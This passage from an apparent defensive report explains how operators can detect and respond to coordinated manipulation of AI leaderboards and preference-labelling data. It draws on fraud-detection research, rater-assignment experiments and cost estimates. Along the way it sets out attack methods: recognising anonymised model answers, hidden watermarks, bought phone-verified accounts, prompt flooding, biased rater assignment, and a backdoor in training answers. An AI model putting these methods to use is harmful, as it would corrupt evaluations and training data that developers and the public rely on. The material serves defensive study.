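The method missed the last two groups because some of their wallets did not close their positions. In the group with no flagged trades, the central wallet always kept at least 3,000 shares, so its score stayed low. The check also somewhat favors the method, because the researchers found some groups by following trades from one suspicious wallet to the next. The money transfers are better evidence, since the method does not use them.

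An older method, which searches for loops of trades that leave everyone's holdings unchanged, found only 26.5 percent of the volume that Sirolly and colleagues' new method flagged. The new method flagged 80.5 percent of what the older one found. Fortune (2024) reported that the research firm Chaos Labs considered about a third of the trading on the 2024 US presidential election to be wash trading. The new method, however, flagged none in the three largest markets on that election, because no cutoff separated suspicious wallets cleanly enough from ordinary traders. In a very busy market, a ring may be too mixed in with other traders for this method to isolate.

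### Links without counterparties

This method relies on counterparties, which votes don't have. Fifty accounts that vote for the same model are connected only through that model, which also connects them to every honest person who votes for it.

An operator could adapt the scoring by replacing counterparties with accounts that vote for the same model in the same hour. An account would then score high if it and the accounts voting alongside it always favored one model. But when a company launches a model, its fans arrive together and would raise one another's scores. Fans have an innocent reason to vote at the same time, whereas a Polymarket trader normally has no reason to care who is on the other side of a trade.

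Some market research looks for groups of investors without using data on who traded with whom. In *Identification of clusters of investors from their real trading activity*, Tumminello, Lillo and colleagues (2011) studied 11,385 investors who traded Nokia shares over 1,300 trading days. For each investor and day, they recorded whether the investor mainly bought, mainly sold, or bought and sold about equally. They then tested, for each pair of investors, whether these behaviors occurred on the same days more often than chance would explain.

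The test covers nine combinations of actions for each of about 65 million pairs, so under the strictest version a link passes only if its p-value is below about 2 in 100 billion. Two investors who each bought on 50 of the 1,300 days would share about two buying days by chance, but they would have to share 16 to pass. Many clusters passed, and some were highly synchronized.

The same test would work on votes, with hours in place of days, but it can't show why people act together. Tumminello and colleagues describe the clusters as a strong form of herding, perhaps because the investors followed similar strategies. They do not suggest that the investors had agreed to act together.

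### Dense groups of accounts and targets

Fake reviews and purchased followers are closer to false votes, because the accounts connect to products or celebrities rather than to one another. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, introduced a widely known method for finding groups of accounts that share many targets. It looks for the set of accounts and targets with the highest value of

g = (total weight of the links inside the set) / (number of accounts and targets in the set)

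Each link has a weight of 1/log(d + 5), where d is the target's total number of links, so following a celebrity counts for less than following an unknown person. FRAUDAR starts with the whole graph, removes the account or target that contributes the least weight, and repeats this until nothing is left. It then returns the highest-scoring set from any step. Hooi and colleagues prove that this set scores at least half as high as the best possible one.

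Fake accounts often follow ordinary people too, as camouflage. This does not help them against FRAUDAR, because it adds links outside the suspicious set and leaves the weights inside unchanged. Tests on Amazon reviews used 200 planted fake accounts and 200 planted targets. FRAUDAR scored above 0.95 on a measure that combines precision and sensitivity once each fake account had reviewed at least about eight of the targets, with or without camouflage.

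On a Twitter graph with 1.47 billion follows, FRAUDAR flagged 4,031 accounts that each followed, on average, 68 percent of a group of 4,313 accounts. The researchers mixed a sample of these followers with unflagged accounts and had people judge them without knowing which were which. The judges found that 57 percent of the sampled followers were fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25 percent of unflagged accounts with similar numbers of followers. The flagged followers clearly included many fraudulent accounts, but an operator who banned them all might have banned many honest people.

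This method is poorly suited to detecting manipulation of a single model. Without the weights, 50 accounts that all target one model have 50 links among 51 points (the accounts and the model), which gives a score of 0.98. Five hundred honest accounts that each voted for 20 of 129 models would score about 16. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) mentions a similar case on the Chinese social network Weibo, where three million fake accounts followed only 20 others. They looked almost like honest users by a common measure of density.

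Vote timing can help detect a group of accounts that targets only one model. Suppose the operator treats each combination of a model and an hour as a separate target. If the fifty accounts vote for the model in the same five hours, they have 250 links among 55 points and score 4.5. Three hundred fans who all vote for a model within one hour after its launch still score just under 1.

Small groups are hard to identify even when they have many links. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2024) studies collusion at computer science conferences, where reviewers say which papers they would like to review. Members of a ring ask to review one another's papers and then praise them. The researchers planted artificial rings in two datasets and tried several detection methods, including FRAUDAR.

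When ten colluders asked to review all of one another's papers, the best method across both datasets achieved an average overlap of 31 percent between the reviewers it named and the real colluders. A method that named ten reviewers, five of them correctly, would score 33 percent, because the two groups would share five of their 15 members. Colluders who escaped detection by every method could still review up to 30 percent of the ring's papers.

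In one dataset, no group of 8 to 12 honest reviewers had all asked for one another's papers. A colluding ring that did so was therefore unlike any honest group of its size, but the detection methods still failed to find it. The methods were not given the ring's size, so they had to compare it with larger, looser groups of honest reviewers, who presumably shared a research field. Jecmen and colleagues conclude that detection also needs other information, such as how closely a paper matches a reviewer's own work.

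### Groups that work together repeatedly

People who sell fake reviews need many customers to make a living, so their accounts appear together on one product after another. Mukherjee, Liu and Glance (2012), in *Spotting Fake Reviewer Groups in Consumer Reviews*, searched about 110,000 Amazon reviews for this pattern and found 7,052 candidate groups whose members had all reviewed at least three of the same products.

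One group included three reviewers who had each given five stars to the same three products within four days, and had reviewed nothing else. None of the nine reviews looked fake, and each reviewer seemed genuine when considered alone. The researchers asked eight employees of online shopping companies to judge 2,431 of the groups. The judges worked separately and agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79. Earlier researchers had found individual fake reviews very hard to recognize, so seeing a whole group at once seems to help analysts considerably.

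The judges received a list of typical warning signs beforehand, which may have made them agree more. Close agreement does not prove the judges were right, since no reviewer confessed.

Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that their method has difficulty catching a group that works together only once. Like CopyCatch, it would therefore miss a manipulator who promotes only one model, unless the hired accounts also work for other people. *Search Rank Fraud De-Anonymization in Online Systems* (2018) studies apps whose developers may have hired several workers to write reviews. It builds a graph linking an app's reviewers by their activity elsewhere, then cuts the graph where the links are weakest to separate the accounts that each worker may control. A comparison site could similarly check whether a model's supporters had earlier backed the same unrelated models together.

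Social media researchers use a wider range of behavior. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, start by guessing what behavior would be suspicious, such as posting the same images. They link accounts to those images, then to one another, and look for clusters. In one case, they found 7,879 Twitter accounts connected by user names that had passed from one account to another.

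Names rarely pass between unrelated accounts, so those connections are suspicious in themselves. Shared images or web addresses are weaker evidence. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) therefore keeps only accounts that have strong connections and are well connected to other well-connected accounts. Pacheco and colleagues recommend that a person inspect every cluster, because their method detects coordination whether or not it is malicious.

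### The price of searching

Even a perfect search method can't find evidence that the votes do not contain. The 83 nats from fifty manipulators with five votes each are overwhelming if somebody has named the accounts in advance, but an operator that searches a million accounts for the most suspicious fifty has an enormous number of groups to choose from. The natural logarithm of that number is

ln [1,000,000! / (50! × 999,950!)] ≈ 542

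The chance that a given group of honest accounts produces L nats or more is at most e^−L. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of many groups does so is at most the sum of their separate chances. The operator therefore needs more than 542 nats to be sure that the best group is not an accident. The votes provide only 83, so each manipulator would have to cast about 33 votes on the target instead of five.

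The bound is conservative because it adds up the chances of all groups as if they had nothing in common, although many differ by only one member. No fifty accounts with five votes each can actually exceed 115 nats. But that limit also applies to the manipulators, and their votes can't be told apart from those of the roughly 78,000 honest accounts that also favored the target every time.

The 542 nats come to 10.8 for each of the fifty accounts. The operator would need 9.9 nats just to reach even odds on a single account considered alone, since only one account in 20,000 is a manipulator. Searching for a group therefore takes no less evidence per account than catching its members one by one if all they share is a preference for one model.

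Noticing that a group exists can be much easier. Suppose the fifty accounts cast their 250 votes over eight days, while honest visitors cast 400 votes a day on the target. This would add about 30 wins a day, and the CUSUM chart described earlier would raise an alert after about eight days on average. By then the target would have about 1,900 honest wins and 240 false ones. The operator would have good reason to suspect manipulation, but about 89 percent of the votes for the target would still be honest.

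### How timing closes the gap

The search becomes much cheaper if the operator forms the groups before looking at whom they voted for. Suppose it divides the million accounts into 20,000 groups of fifty, based on when they vote or on shared devices. It then has only 20,000 groups to test, so the penalty falls from 542 nats to

ln 20,000 ≈ 9.9

Requiring another 6.9 nats of evidence reduces the chance of any false alarm to one in 1,000. The total requirement of 16.8 nats is well below the 83 nats that the manipulators' votes supply. The groups can contain some errors, but too many honest members would cancel out the evidence.

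Timing alone can also be strong evidence. Suppose two accounts each vote in ten different hours of a 720-hour month, and eight of those hours are the same. If people voted evenly around the clock, the chance of this much overlap would be about one in 900 trillion, so an operator would not expect to see it even among 500 billion pairs of accounts. But most people vote when they are awake and free. If they all voted within the same 200 busy hours, about 18 unrelated pairs out of the 500 billion would overlap this much. A ring of fifty accounts would still stand out, because its members could form up to 1,225 such pairs with one another.

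Account creation times can be equally revealing. The Polymarket group in which the scoring method flagged nothing included 1,811 wallets all created within 18 minutes. Checking creation times would have exposed it immediately. Sirolly and colleagues suggest using differences in wallet age as an alternative starting score.

A manipulator can open accounts gradually and give each one a random schedule. This takes more time than money, and someone who has bet on the ranking on a particular date may not have enough time. Strangers paid to vote also tend to act soon after they receive their instructions, unless the manipulator sends the instructions on different days.

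### Honest communities

Many honest people vote alike because they share a language, a profession or a political view. Mukherjee and colleagues noticed that many people review the iPod, the iPhone and the iPad simply because they like Apple products. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) linked accounts that shared the same hashtags, websites, images or wording, or reposted the same people. It found 11 large groups with 542 accounts in total and describes them as potential "coordinated campaigns or factions", but the similarity of their posts could not show which they were.

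A more suitable baseline removes part of the problem. Suppose a model wins 80 percent of comparisons in Spanish but 60 percent overall. An operator that uses the overall figure will link many Spanish speakers who have never met. If it uses the Spanish figure, their residuals average zero and the links disappear. Fifty manipulators who write in Spanish and vote for the model 95 percent of the time would still supply about 23 nats of evidence with five votes each, which is enough if timing or devices have already singled them out.

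Politics is harder to correct for, because a site doesn't know its visitors' views and should probably not try to record them. It can instead estimate common tastes from the votes, for example by grouping people who prefer short answers or a cautious tone. But a large enough ring may show up in the estimate as another common taste, and correcting for it would then hide the ring.

A real preference for a style of answer should also carry over to other models. People who like a model for its short answers should favor short answers from its competitors, and should stop favoring the model if a new version becomes long-winded. Hired voters choose whichever answer they recognize as the model's, by its name or some other clue. An operator can test for this by comparing a group's votes before and after an update to the model, or by showing the group's members the same answers.

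Communities also form and dissolve differently from rings. Fans join at different times, ask about their own interests and leave gradually. Some vote against their favorite model when it gives a wrong answer. Hired accounts may start together, ask questions chosen mainly to identify the target model, and stop when the campaign ends. Honest fans may also start suddenly after a model launch, so the questions accounts ask and the wrong answers they vote for are better clues than their start dates.

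Coordination is hardest to detect when a company asks its followers to vote for its new model. The accounts belong to different people, many of whom sincerely prefer the model, but they are following a common plan to change its rank. Their votes and timing could look exactly like spontaneous enthusiasm for the launch. The clearest evidence of the plan would be the company's request, which an operator would have to find outside the voting records.

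## Random assignment and planted comparisons

Traders decide what to buy, so an exchange can only study the choices they make. Feedback operators have more control over what each account sees. A vendor decides which comparisons go to which rater, and Arena picks the two models that answer a visitor's prompt. An operator can use this control to keep manipulators away from their target, or to show suspicious accounts comparisons chosen to reveal manipulation.

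### Keeping manipulators from choosing their items

Suppose 100 raters label 10,000 comparisons, with three labels on each, and 100 of the comparisons concern the target. If raters can pick their own work, two colluders can take all 100 and outvote the third rater every time. If the vendor assigns the work at random, even five colluders will probably not form a majority on a single target comparison. They will supply about 15 of the 300 labels on the target, or 5 percent, the same as their share of the workforce.

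Random assignment matters most on obscure subjects, because it prevents a small group from supplying most of the labels. It also stops an attacker from choosing which labels to flip, which Wu and colleagues' simulated attacker could do.

Computer science conferences could use the same defense against rings of colluding reviewers. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (2020) proposes a lottery that limits each reviewer's chance of getting any particular paper. With a limit of 50 percent, a colluder who looks like the perfect reviewer for a friend's paper still misses it at least half the time. The lottery also sends some papers to less suitable reviewers. *Tradeoffs in Preventing Manipulation in Paper Bidding for Reviewer Assignment* (2022) found that a limit of 50 percent preserved 90.8 percent of the usual match quality on data from one 2018 conference.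 *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) puts the loss at 5 to 15 percent. Nobody can measure how much manipulation the lottery prevents at a real conference, because nobody knows which reviewers were cheating. The lottery also does nothing to stop colluders who still get each other's papers.

Most preference labels need no special expertise, so assigning them to raters at random should cost a vendor little. Random assignment protects less when few raters are qualified. If only six raters can judge medical answers, two of them collude, and three are drawn at random for each comparison, the colluders will form a majority on about a fifth of the medical comparisons.

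Random assignment also gives the operator an exact baseline for what an account should see, but only if the site records the odds for each comparison. Chen and colleagues note that Arena changes these odds as it adds and retires models. The baseline doesn't cover how honest people vote, which the operator still has to estimate from data.

### How many false votes a result can survive

An operator who controls which pairs are shown can also calculate how many false votes a result can withstand. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses the example of a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on model A in every vote between A and B. With a bet size of 0.2, each win for A multiplies the money by 1.1 and each loss multiplies it by 0.9. The operator may use earlier votes to choose the next pair, but must choose it before the vote.

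If A never has an advantage over B, honest votes give the gambler at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 units. A forged vote can multiply the money by at most 1.1. If the gambler now has K units, the number of forged votes that the result can survive is

ln(K / 20) / ln(1.1)

rounded down. When A has won 600 of 1,000 votes, K is about 3.4 million and the result can survive 126 forged votes. If attackers can see honest votes and change them, the number drops to 60, because turning a loss into a win multiplies the money by 1.1/0.9.

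Using 1.8 million real votes from Chatbot Arena, Khosravi and Huo found that the order of clearly separated models could stay the same despite about 2,000 forged votes. When they made claims about all pairs at once, they could not certify that one version of GPT-4o was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even assuming no votes were forged. An operator can use the method to find which places in the ranking need the closest surveillance, but not to identify manipulators.

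### Creating overlap between suspects

A vendor can create the shared comparisons that group detection needs and usually lacks. Suppose that fifty of its 1,000 raters look suspicious because they work at the same times. The vendor selects 100 comparisons involving a likely target, all close enough that honest raters would split evenly. It assigns each comparison to two suspects and one other rater, so each suspect judges four extra comparisons. If the suspects always back the target, the agreement score Z, calculated over all 100 pairs of suspects' labels, is 10. Independent raters would almost never score above 4.

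The vendor could instead show the same few comparisons to all fifty suspects, but if ordinary comparisons go to three raters each, a controller who sees the same comparison in ten accounts will know it is a test. A comparison that appears in two accounts is much less conspicuous, because if every rater judges 300 comparisons, about 700 of the vendor's 100,000 will reach two or more of the fifty suspects by chance.

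*Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes two defenses against people who run many accounts. One groups similar workers and tests the groups with a few gold questions. The other assigns gold questions to workers at random, which makes the questions harder to recognize.

### Testing for one particular bias

Planted comparisons can also test a single account. The operator chooses a pair in which the target's answer is clearly worse, and first asks trusted raters to judge the pair. Suppose only 10 percent of them prefer the target's answer. Someone who votes for the target 95 percent of the time then provides about 2 nats of evidence per vote, six times as much as in the earlier example. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes four such comparisons, instead of about 2,100 ordinary ones. An honest rater would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing the target all four times.

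A planted pair needs only a known split among trusted raters, not a correct answer like a gold question, so it can also work for questions of taste or politics. A sincere rater with unusual tastes might still fail, so the target's answer should be worse for a different reason in each pair, such as a factual error in one and poor organization in another. A rater who likes long answers might sincerely prefer the target's answer when it rambles, but that taste is no reason to prefer an answer with a wrong date.

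A manipulator could pass the planted comparisons by voting honestly whenever the target does badly, but this would weaken the attack. Voting for the target when its answer is clearly worse nearly always changes the outcome, whereas on evenly matched pairs it does so only half the time, because an honest voter would have chosen the target in the other half.

The operator has to guess the target, and can sensibly start with a new model or the subject of a large bet. It should also keep votes on the planted comparisons out of training and rankings, because it chose those pairs to make the target look bad.

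Planting comparisons is harder on a comparison site, where visitors want answers to their own questions. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) suggests running two leaderboards. On one, verified users would judge responses to a changing set of prompts chosen by the site. On the other, anyone could try the models with their own prompts. A large difference between the two rankings would be a warning sign. But the rankings could also differ without any manipulation, because verified users may have different tastes from the public and would see different prompts. If the site also showed its chosen prompts to a random sample of ordinary visitors, its operators could tell how much of the difference came from the prompts.

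### A leaderboard with deliberate errors

The operator also controls the scores that manipulators see. In the trap that Huang and colleagues simulated, the operator publishes slightly wrong scores, with errors drawn from a bell curve, and checks which accounts copy them. The test uses the likelihood ratio

Λ = P(votes | published scores) / P(votes | true scores)

and suspects accounts for which Λ is high. Both probabilities come from the Bradley-Terry formula.

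Suppose two models are equally good, but the published scores put one of them 100 points ahead on the chess-style scale. A manipulator who imitates the published scores votes for that model 64 percent of the time, while honest voters choose it 50 percent of the time. Each vote provides about 0.04 nats of evidence, so the operator needs about 174 votes to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 that the voter is a manipulator. If the published gap is wrong by 50 points instead, the operator needs about 670 votes, so halving the error roughly quadruples the number needed.

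Larger errors therefore speed up detection but make the public ranking less accurate. An operator could limit this inaccuracy by falsifying the scores of only a few models and showing suspicious accounts more comparisons between them. Even then, an attacker could calculate more accurate scores from the votes that Arena releases to researchers.

### When users write the prompts

Random assignment of models is much less useful if the visitor can recognize them. Huang and colleagues did this with a simple program that learned, for each prompt and target model, from the words in 50 answers from the target and 50 from other models. Mathematics problems and prompts in languages other than English worked especially well. They estimated that building the detector cost $440.

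A site can make recognition more expensive by rejecting prompts that somebody has used before. The attacker would then have to train a new program for each prompt, at about $2.20 each. For the 45,000 prompts it took to raise a model from second place to first, training would cost about $99,000. The defense would not work against a developer that hides a watermark, a recognizable pattern, in its own model's answers.

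Random assignment also can't stop attackers who vote honestly but ask questions that suit the target. *Leaderboard Hacking* tested this attack on about 100,000 public votes covering 55 models. The researchers added up to 10,000 copies of existing votes in the language where the target did best. Extra votes on Hungarian prompts moved one model from 33rd to 18th place, and as few as 500 votes changed some ranks. The paper recommends sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight. This would make flooding the site with Hungarian questions less effective, but the site would have to decide how much Hungarian should count.

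A developer can even influence the pool of models that the site draws from. In the same paper, adding ten copies of a well-chosen competitor raised one target model from 19th to 4th place. The best competitor to copy is one that loses to the target but usually beats the target's rivals. The voters in this attack are all honest, so the site has to look for signs of the attack in the models that developers submit.

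### Honest judgments and a biased assignment

Training on honest labels can also give a model a behavior that no rater intended. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model to give better answers when it mentioned AI. Further training on labels based only on quality led it to mention AI in nearly every answer.

Whoever assigns work to raters can deliberately bias the labels. Suppose one rater is strict about health advice and another is strict about politics. The assigner can get more "unsafe" labels by giving each rater the subject they are strict about, or fewer by swapping the subjects. In both cases, the raters label honestly and do the same amount of work.

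Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, tested how far an organizer can steer a model by choosing who judges which items. They used existing datasets in which many people had judged the same items, so they could simulate different assignments without inventing any judgments. The simulated organizer could see people's past judgments but not their judgments on the new items. A program predicted how each person would judge each new item, based on the average view and how that person had differed from it on similar items. The organizer then chose the assignment with the highest predicted total.

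The organizer had to keep every person's workload and the number of judges per item the same as in a reference assignment. In the safety experiments, each item's judges also had to have the same demographic mix. These rules prevent some obvious tricks, such as giving more work to people who are strict about everything, but the organizer can still match people to the subjects on which they are strict.

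The safety experiments used DICES, a dataset of judgments on whether a chatbot's answers are safe. The researchers trained a language model with 2 billion parameters to predict the judgments, then counted how many new answers it flagged as unsafe. They compared the result with the average for six reference assignments that followed the same rules but ignored past judgments:

| People | Answers used in training | Change in unsafe flags (percentage points) | 95% interval |
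|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 104 | 104 (first set) | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| 104 | 104 (second set) | +5.0 | 0.1 to 12.7 |
| 144 | 144 | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| 144 | 432 | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

In the first result, the labels changed far less than the model did. The biased assignment produced 137 "unsafe" judgments out of 312, compared with an average of about 108 in the reference assignments. Many of the model's scores were presumably close to the cutoff, so a small shift moved them across it. An attacker would have had to flip about 94 of the 312 labels in a reference assignment to get the same training data.

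The other three effects were much smaller, and two of them are uncertain. The interval in the last row includes zero, and an earlier comparison with only two reference assignments gave a change of −5.5 points. For the second set of answers, the interval includes zero when calculated another way. With so few labels, even assignments that ignore past judgments can produce very different models. In the first set, one of the two original reference assignments produced a model that flagged nothing, and the other produced one that flagged about 31 percent.

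The evidence from the second dataset, Road, is more consistent. For this dataset, 48 people rated how hazardous the traffic looked in short videos. Each person rated 18 of the 288 training videos, and each video had three raters. An organizer who wanted higher hazard scores raised the trained model's predictions by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale (interval 2.4 to 4.9), and one who wanted lower scores reduced them by 3.5 points (2.6 to 4.4). The gap between the two models almost disappeared when the researchers shuffled each person's unusual ratings across past videos, so the organizer needed to know what each person was strict about.

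### Fixing part of the assignment by a public rule

The remedy that worked best on Road was to let the organizer choose only half of the assignments. A public rule that ignored all judgments set the other 432 of the 864 pairings of people and videos. The gap between the high-scoring and low-scoring models fell from 7.0 to 2.8 points, a reduction of 4.3 (interval 3.5 to 5.1). A different type of image model showed a similar reduction. Everyone still did the same amount of work, and each video still had three raters.

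Liu and colleagues also tried making each person judge a fixed number of items from each of several content groups. This reduced the gap on Road, but on DICES it did not clearly help and may have made the problem worse.

If every assignment were fixed, the organizer would have no influence, but organizations often need someone to match tasks to people's expertise and working hours. All of these experiments were simulations with small models that scored items, so nobody knows how large the effect would be on a commercial chatbot.

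Tests of raters would find nothing wrong, because each rater is honest, works independently and may have an excellent record. An auditor has to examine the assignments instead, and could use each rater's past judgments to predict the total of the labels that the actual assignment would produce, then do the same for 1,000 random assignments that follow the same rules. If the actual assignment has a higher predicted total than all 1,000, a random assignment would score that high only about one time in 1,000. An innocent reason, such as sending medical questions to doctors who are strict about medicine, could explain the result, so the auditor also needs a record of how the organizer assigned the work and which past judgments the organizer could see.

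## From an alert to a decision

These tests give the operator a list of suspicious accounts, but many of the people behind them will be honest. The operator's response should depend on how strong the evidence is and who would be harmed by a mistake.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose manipulators control 100 of 10,000 accounts, and a test has the 52 percent sensitivity and 4 percent false positive rate that Chiang and colleagues found in their small trial. The test would flag 52 of the manipulators' accounts and 396 of the 9,900 honest ones, so its precision would be 52/448, or about 12 percent. If manipulators controlled only ten accounts, precision would be about 1 percent. The trial used spammers, so the test would probably catch less than 52 percent of manipulators' accounts.

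A second test helps a great deal if it is independent, meaning that honest people who fail the first test are no more likely than other honest people to fail the second. Before any test, the odds that an account belongs to a manipulator are 1 to 99. An alert multiplies those odds by 0.52/0.04, or 13. A second, independent alert with the same error rates multiplies them by 13 again, which gives odds of 169 to 99, or a precision of 63 percent. About 27 manipulators and 16 honest accounts fail both tests. A third such test would raise precision to 96 percent, but only 14 of the 100 manipulators would fail all three.

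Two tests of how unusual an account's votes are would not be independent, because an honest voter with rare tastes tends to fail both. If three quarters of the 396 honest accounts also fail the second test, along with 90 percent of the flagged manipulators, the operator is left with 47 manipulators and 297 honest accounts, and precision rises only from 12 to 14 percent. A shared device or payout account is a better second signal because it comes from a different record. It can still mislead, since colleagues in one office may share both an internet address and a professional taste in answers.

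A vendor can also use a more demanding second test, because it only has to test 448 accounts. It could give each of them four of the planted comparisons described earlier, in which 10 percent of honest raters would prefer the target's answer. About 42 of the 52 manipulators would choose the target's answer all four times, and probably none of the honest raters would. But the first test selected honest raters with unusual tastes. If they prefer the target's answer 40 percent of the time, about ten of them would also choose it all four times, and precision would be 81 percent.

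### Triage and the written case

At 20 minutes each, 448 alerts take an analyst about 150 hours. A sensible way to triage them is by how much damage the accounts could do. For a leaderboard, the analyst can recalculate the ranking without the flagged votes. If no model changes place, the case can wait. There is no such quick check for training data, so the analyst might start with subjects where the flagged accounts supply a large share of the labels.

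Combining alerts that share a device, a schedule or a target also helps. If one controller runs all 52 flagged manipulator accounts, their alerts may form a single case, while most of the 396 honest accounts should have little in common.

The analyst then looks for a different kind of evidence, and for an innocent explanation such as a launch, a change to the site or a shared workplace. If none fits, the analyst records the accounts, target, labels and evidence, and explains which innocent explanations they ruled out and why. Someone who did not build the case should decide it, particularly if a rater could lose their job.

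Closed cases show how often alerts are wrong, but not how many manipulators the tests miss. In the example, 48 manipulators remain among 9,552 unflagged accounts, so a random sample of 200 would contain about one manipulator. An operator could learn more by paying testers to run sham campaigns, keeping their votes out of the results, and counting how many of the testers' accounts set off alerts.

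### Matching the response to the evidence

Let p be the probability that an account manipulates, H the harm of leaving a manipulator alone, and C the harm of acting against an honest person. Acting does more good than harm when

p > C / (C + H)

If discarding an honest person's labels does a tenth as much harm as using a manipulator's, the operator should discard labels once p exceeds 9 percent. A single alert puts p at 12 percent, which is enough. If dismissing an honest rater is nine times as bad as keeping a manipulator, p has to exceed 90 percent, and even two independent alerts leave it well below that. An operator therefore needs much less evidence to discard a rater's labels than to dismiss the rater.

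The mildest response is to give a flagged account's votes less weight. Counting the 448 flagged accounts at half weight would remove about a quarter of the manipulators' influence and 2 percent of the honest votes. Excluding those accounts would remove half of the manipulators' influence and 4 percent of the honest votes, which would widen the ranking's margin of error by only about 2 percent. Bias is a more serious problem, because the lost votes come disproportionately from people with unusual tastes, which moves the ranking toward the majority's preferences. Filtering also shifted the verdicts in the harm-rating data described earlier.

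Arena's experience suggests that filtering votes can have little effect on a large leaderboard. In January 2026, Arena began applying its vote filters, including those for data quality, more consistently to all votes. It reported minimal changes in rank but warned of larger score swings for models with few votes.

The next step up is quarantine, in which the operator stores the labels but does not use them until somebody has examined the case. The operator can then ask for an identity check, which takes most honest people a few minutes and requires them to give up some privacy. To catch rented accounts, the operator would have to repeat the check while the person is working.

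Removing an account stops its manipulation but also lets the manipulator know it was detected. Someone who loses accounts one at a time can work out which behavior sets off the alerts. An operator reveals less by removing a whole group at once, or by letting the accounts keep voting and quietly ignoring their votes. The second option is easier to justify on a free website than at a labelling firm, where raters would spend hours on work that nobody will use.

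### Undoing the damage

An operator can easily correct a leaderboard by deleting the false votes and recalculating the ranking. TTS Arena's *Ranking* explains that the site, which ranks speech models, fits the Bradley-Terry formula to its whole vote history at once. The order of the votes therefore makes no difference, and the new ranking is the same as if nobody had cast the false ones. Recalculating should take minutes at most, since the basic formula needs only the number of wins for each pair of models. LMArena's open-source leaderboard program runs more than 30 times as fast as the previous version.

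An operator that knows the dates of a campaign can also discard all votes from that period. In July 2026 Arena recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward. Arena gave no reason in its changelog, but the same remedy would work against a campaign that had ended by a known date. Correcting a ranking can't reverse bets already paid out or funding rounds already closed.

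A trained model is much harder to correct, because training mixes the influence of all the labels in the same set of weights. The developer can go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but loses every improvement made since. It can also retrain the model without the bad labels. If they were used in the third of five rounds of training, the developer has to start from the model saved after the second round and repeat the last three. It can do this only if it saved that model and recorded which labels it used in each round. By the time it finds the bad labels, the developer may also have used the model's answers to train other models.

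Adding honest labels on the target subject would cost less, but the developer has to know what the target was. It also may not work on a backdoor in the preference labels, because the backdoor that Sanderson and colleagues suppressed this way was in the example answers.

The difference in cost is a strong argument for holding labels before training on them. In the earlier example, a CUSUM chart took about eight days to raise an alert. If an investigation takes another two weeks, the developer needs to hold labels for about three weeks. With 10,000 new labels a week, about 30,000 would be on hold at any time. Training would start three weeks late but would then receive as many labels a week as before.

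Developers prefer labels on answers from a recent version of the model, though, and three-week-old labels may describe a version they have already replaced. Developers could hold only the riskier labels, such as those from new accounts or on subjects that few people rate. A manipulator who spread a campaign over several months would still get some labels through before the pattern became visible.

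Arena has also held back votes, but for a different reason. In March 2026, it began collecting votes from the converted chats mentioned earlier, but it counted none until it had corrected their biases in May. It planned to add the older votes gradually over the following month.

Delaying a suspicious score may be harder. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site can't pause or stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and will release the score at the end. The rule presumably stops developers from withdrawing models that do badly. But the site also promises to wait until a rating has stabilized before releasing it, and it could reasonably wait longer while a case of manipulation is unresolved.

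### What an attack costs

Surveillance can also work by making manipulation too expensive. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* gives a formula for the attacker's cost:

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector

N is the number of actions the attack requires, m is the number that one account can perform, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole account. c_account is the price of each account, c_action is the price of each action, and c_detector is the cost of building the program that recognizes the target's answers.

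Without defenses, an attacker can do everything from one account and each action is almost free, so the only significant cost left is the $440 for the program. This estimate is high because it assumes the prices of the most expensive models tested and covers 200 prompts, although an attacker may need only a few. A developer promoting its own model could avoid even this cost by comparing the anonymous answers with its own log of the model's most recent outputs.

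Now suppose the site requires a phone number for each account and limits how many prompts an account can send during the campaign. Moving the second-placed model to first took 45,000 interactions in the paper's simulation. For the price of an account, the best recent figures come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Researchers there tracked what sellers charge to pass the text-message check that many websites require at sign-up. In the year to July 2025, the average was $0.26 for a US number and $4.93 for a Japanese one:

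| Prompts per account | Accounts needed | Cost with US numbers | Cost with Japanese numbers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 90 | $23 | $444 |
| 50 | 900 | $234 | $4,437 |
| 10 | 4,500 | $1,170 | $22,185 |

A limit of 50 prompts a day for ten days (the first row) adds almost nothing to an attacker's cost. Even under the strictest limit, an attack using US phone numbers costs less than a used car. To raise the cost much further, the site would have to accept only numbers from countries where they are expensive, which would shut out most of its visitors.

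These are averages over many websites, and Arena may not be among them. Cheap phone numbers also often fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked only 21 percent of the time, while another's worked more than 90 percent. Much of the difference arises because many platforms block virtual numbers, which are cheaper than numbers on physical SIM cards. If the attacker had to pay for every failed attempt, a 21 percent success rate would raise the price of a successful verification from $0.26 to about $1.24.

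Stricter identity checks would raise the price of accounts further but would not end the trade. *SecuritySnack*, from the security company DomainTools, describes a shop that offers TikTok accounts advertised as having passed China's real-name check. Another shop sells Google Ads accounts with a trusted status for £5 to €300.

Limits also affect honest users. The voting records in the simulation average 3.5 votes per user, so many visitors would never reach a limit of ten prompts, but it would stop the most active voters. Huang and colleagues suggest basing the limit on honest users' typical activity, such as the median. They also warn that requiring a login would end anonymity, which may change who takes part and how they behave.

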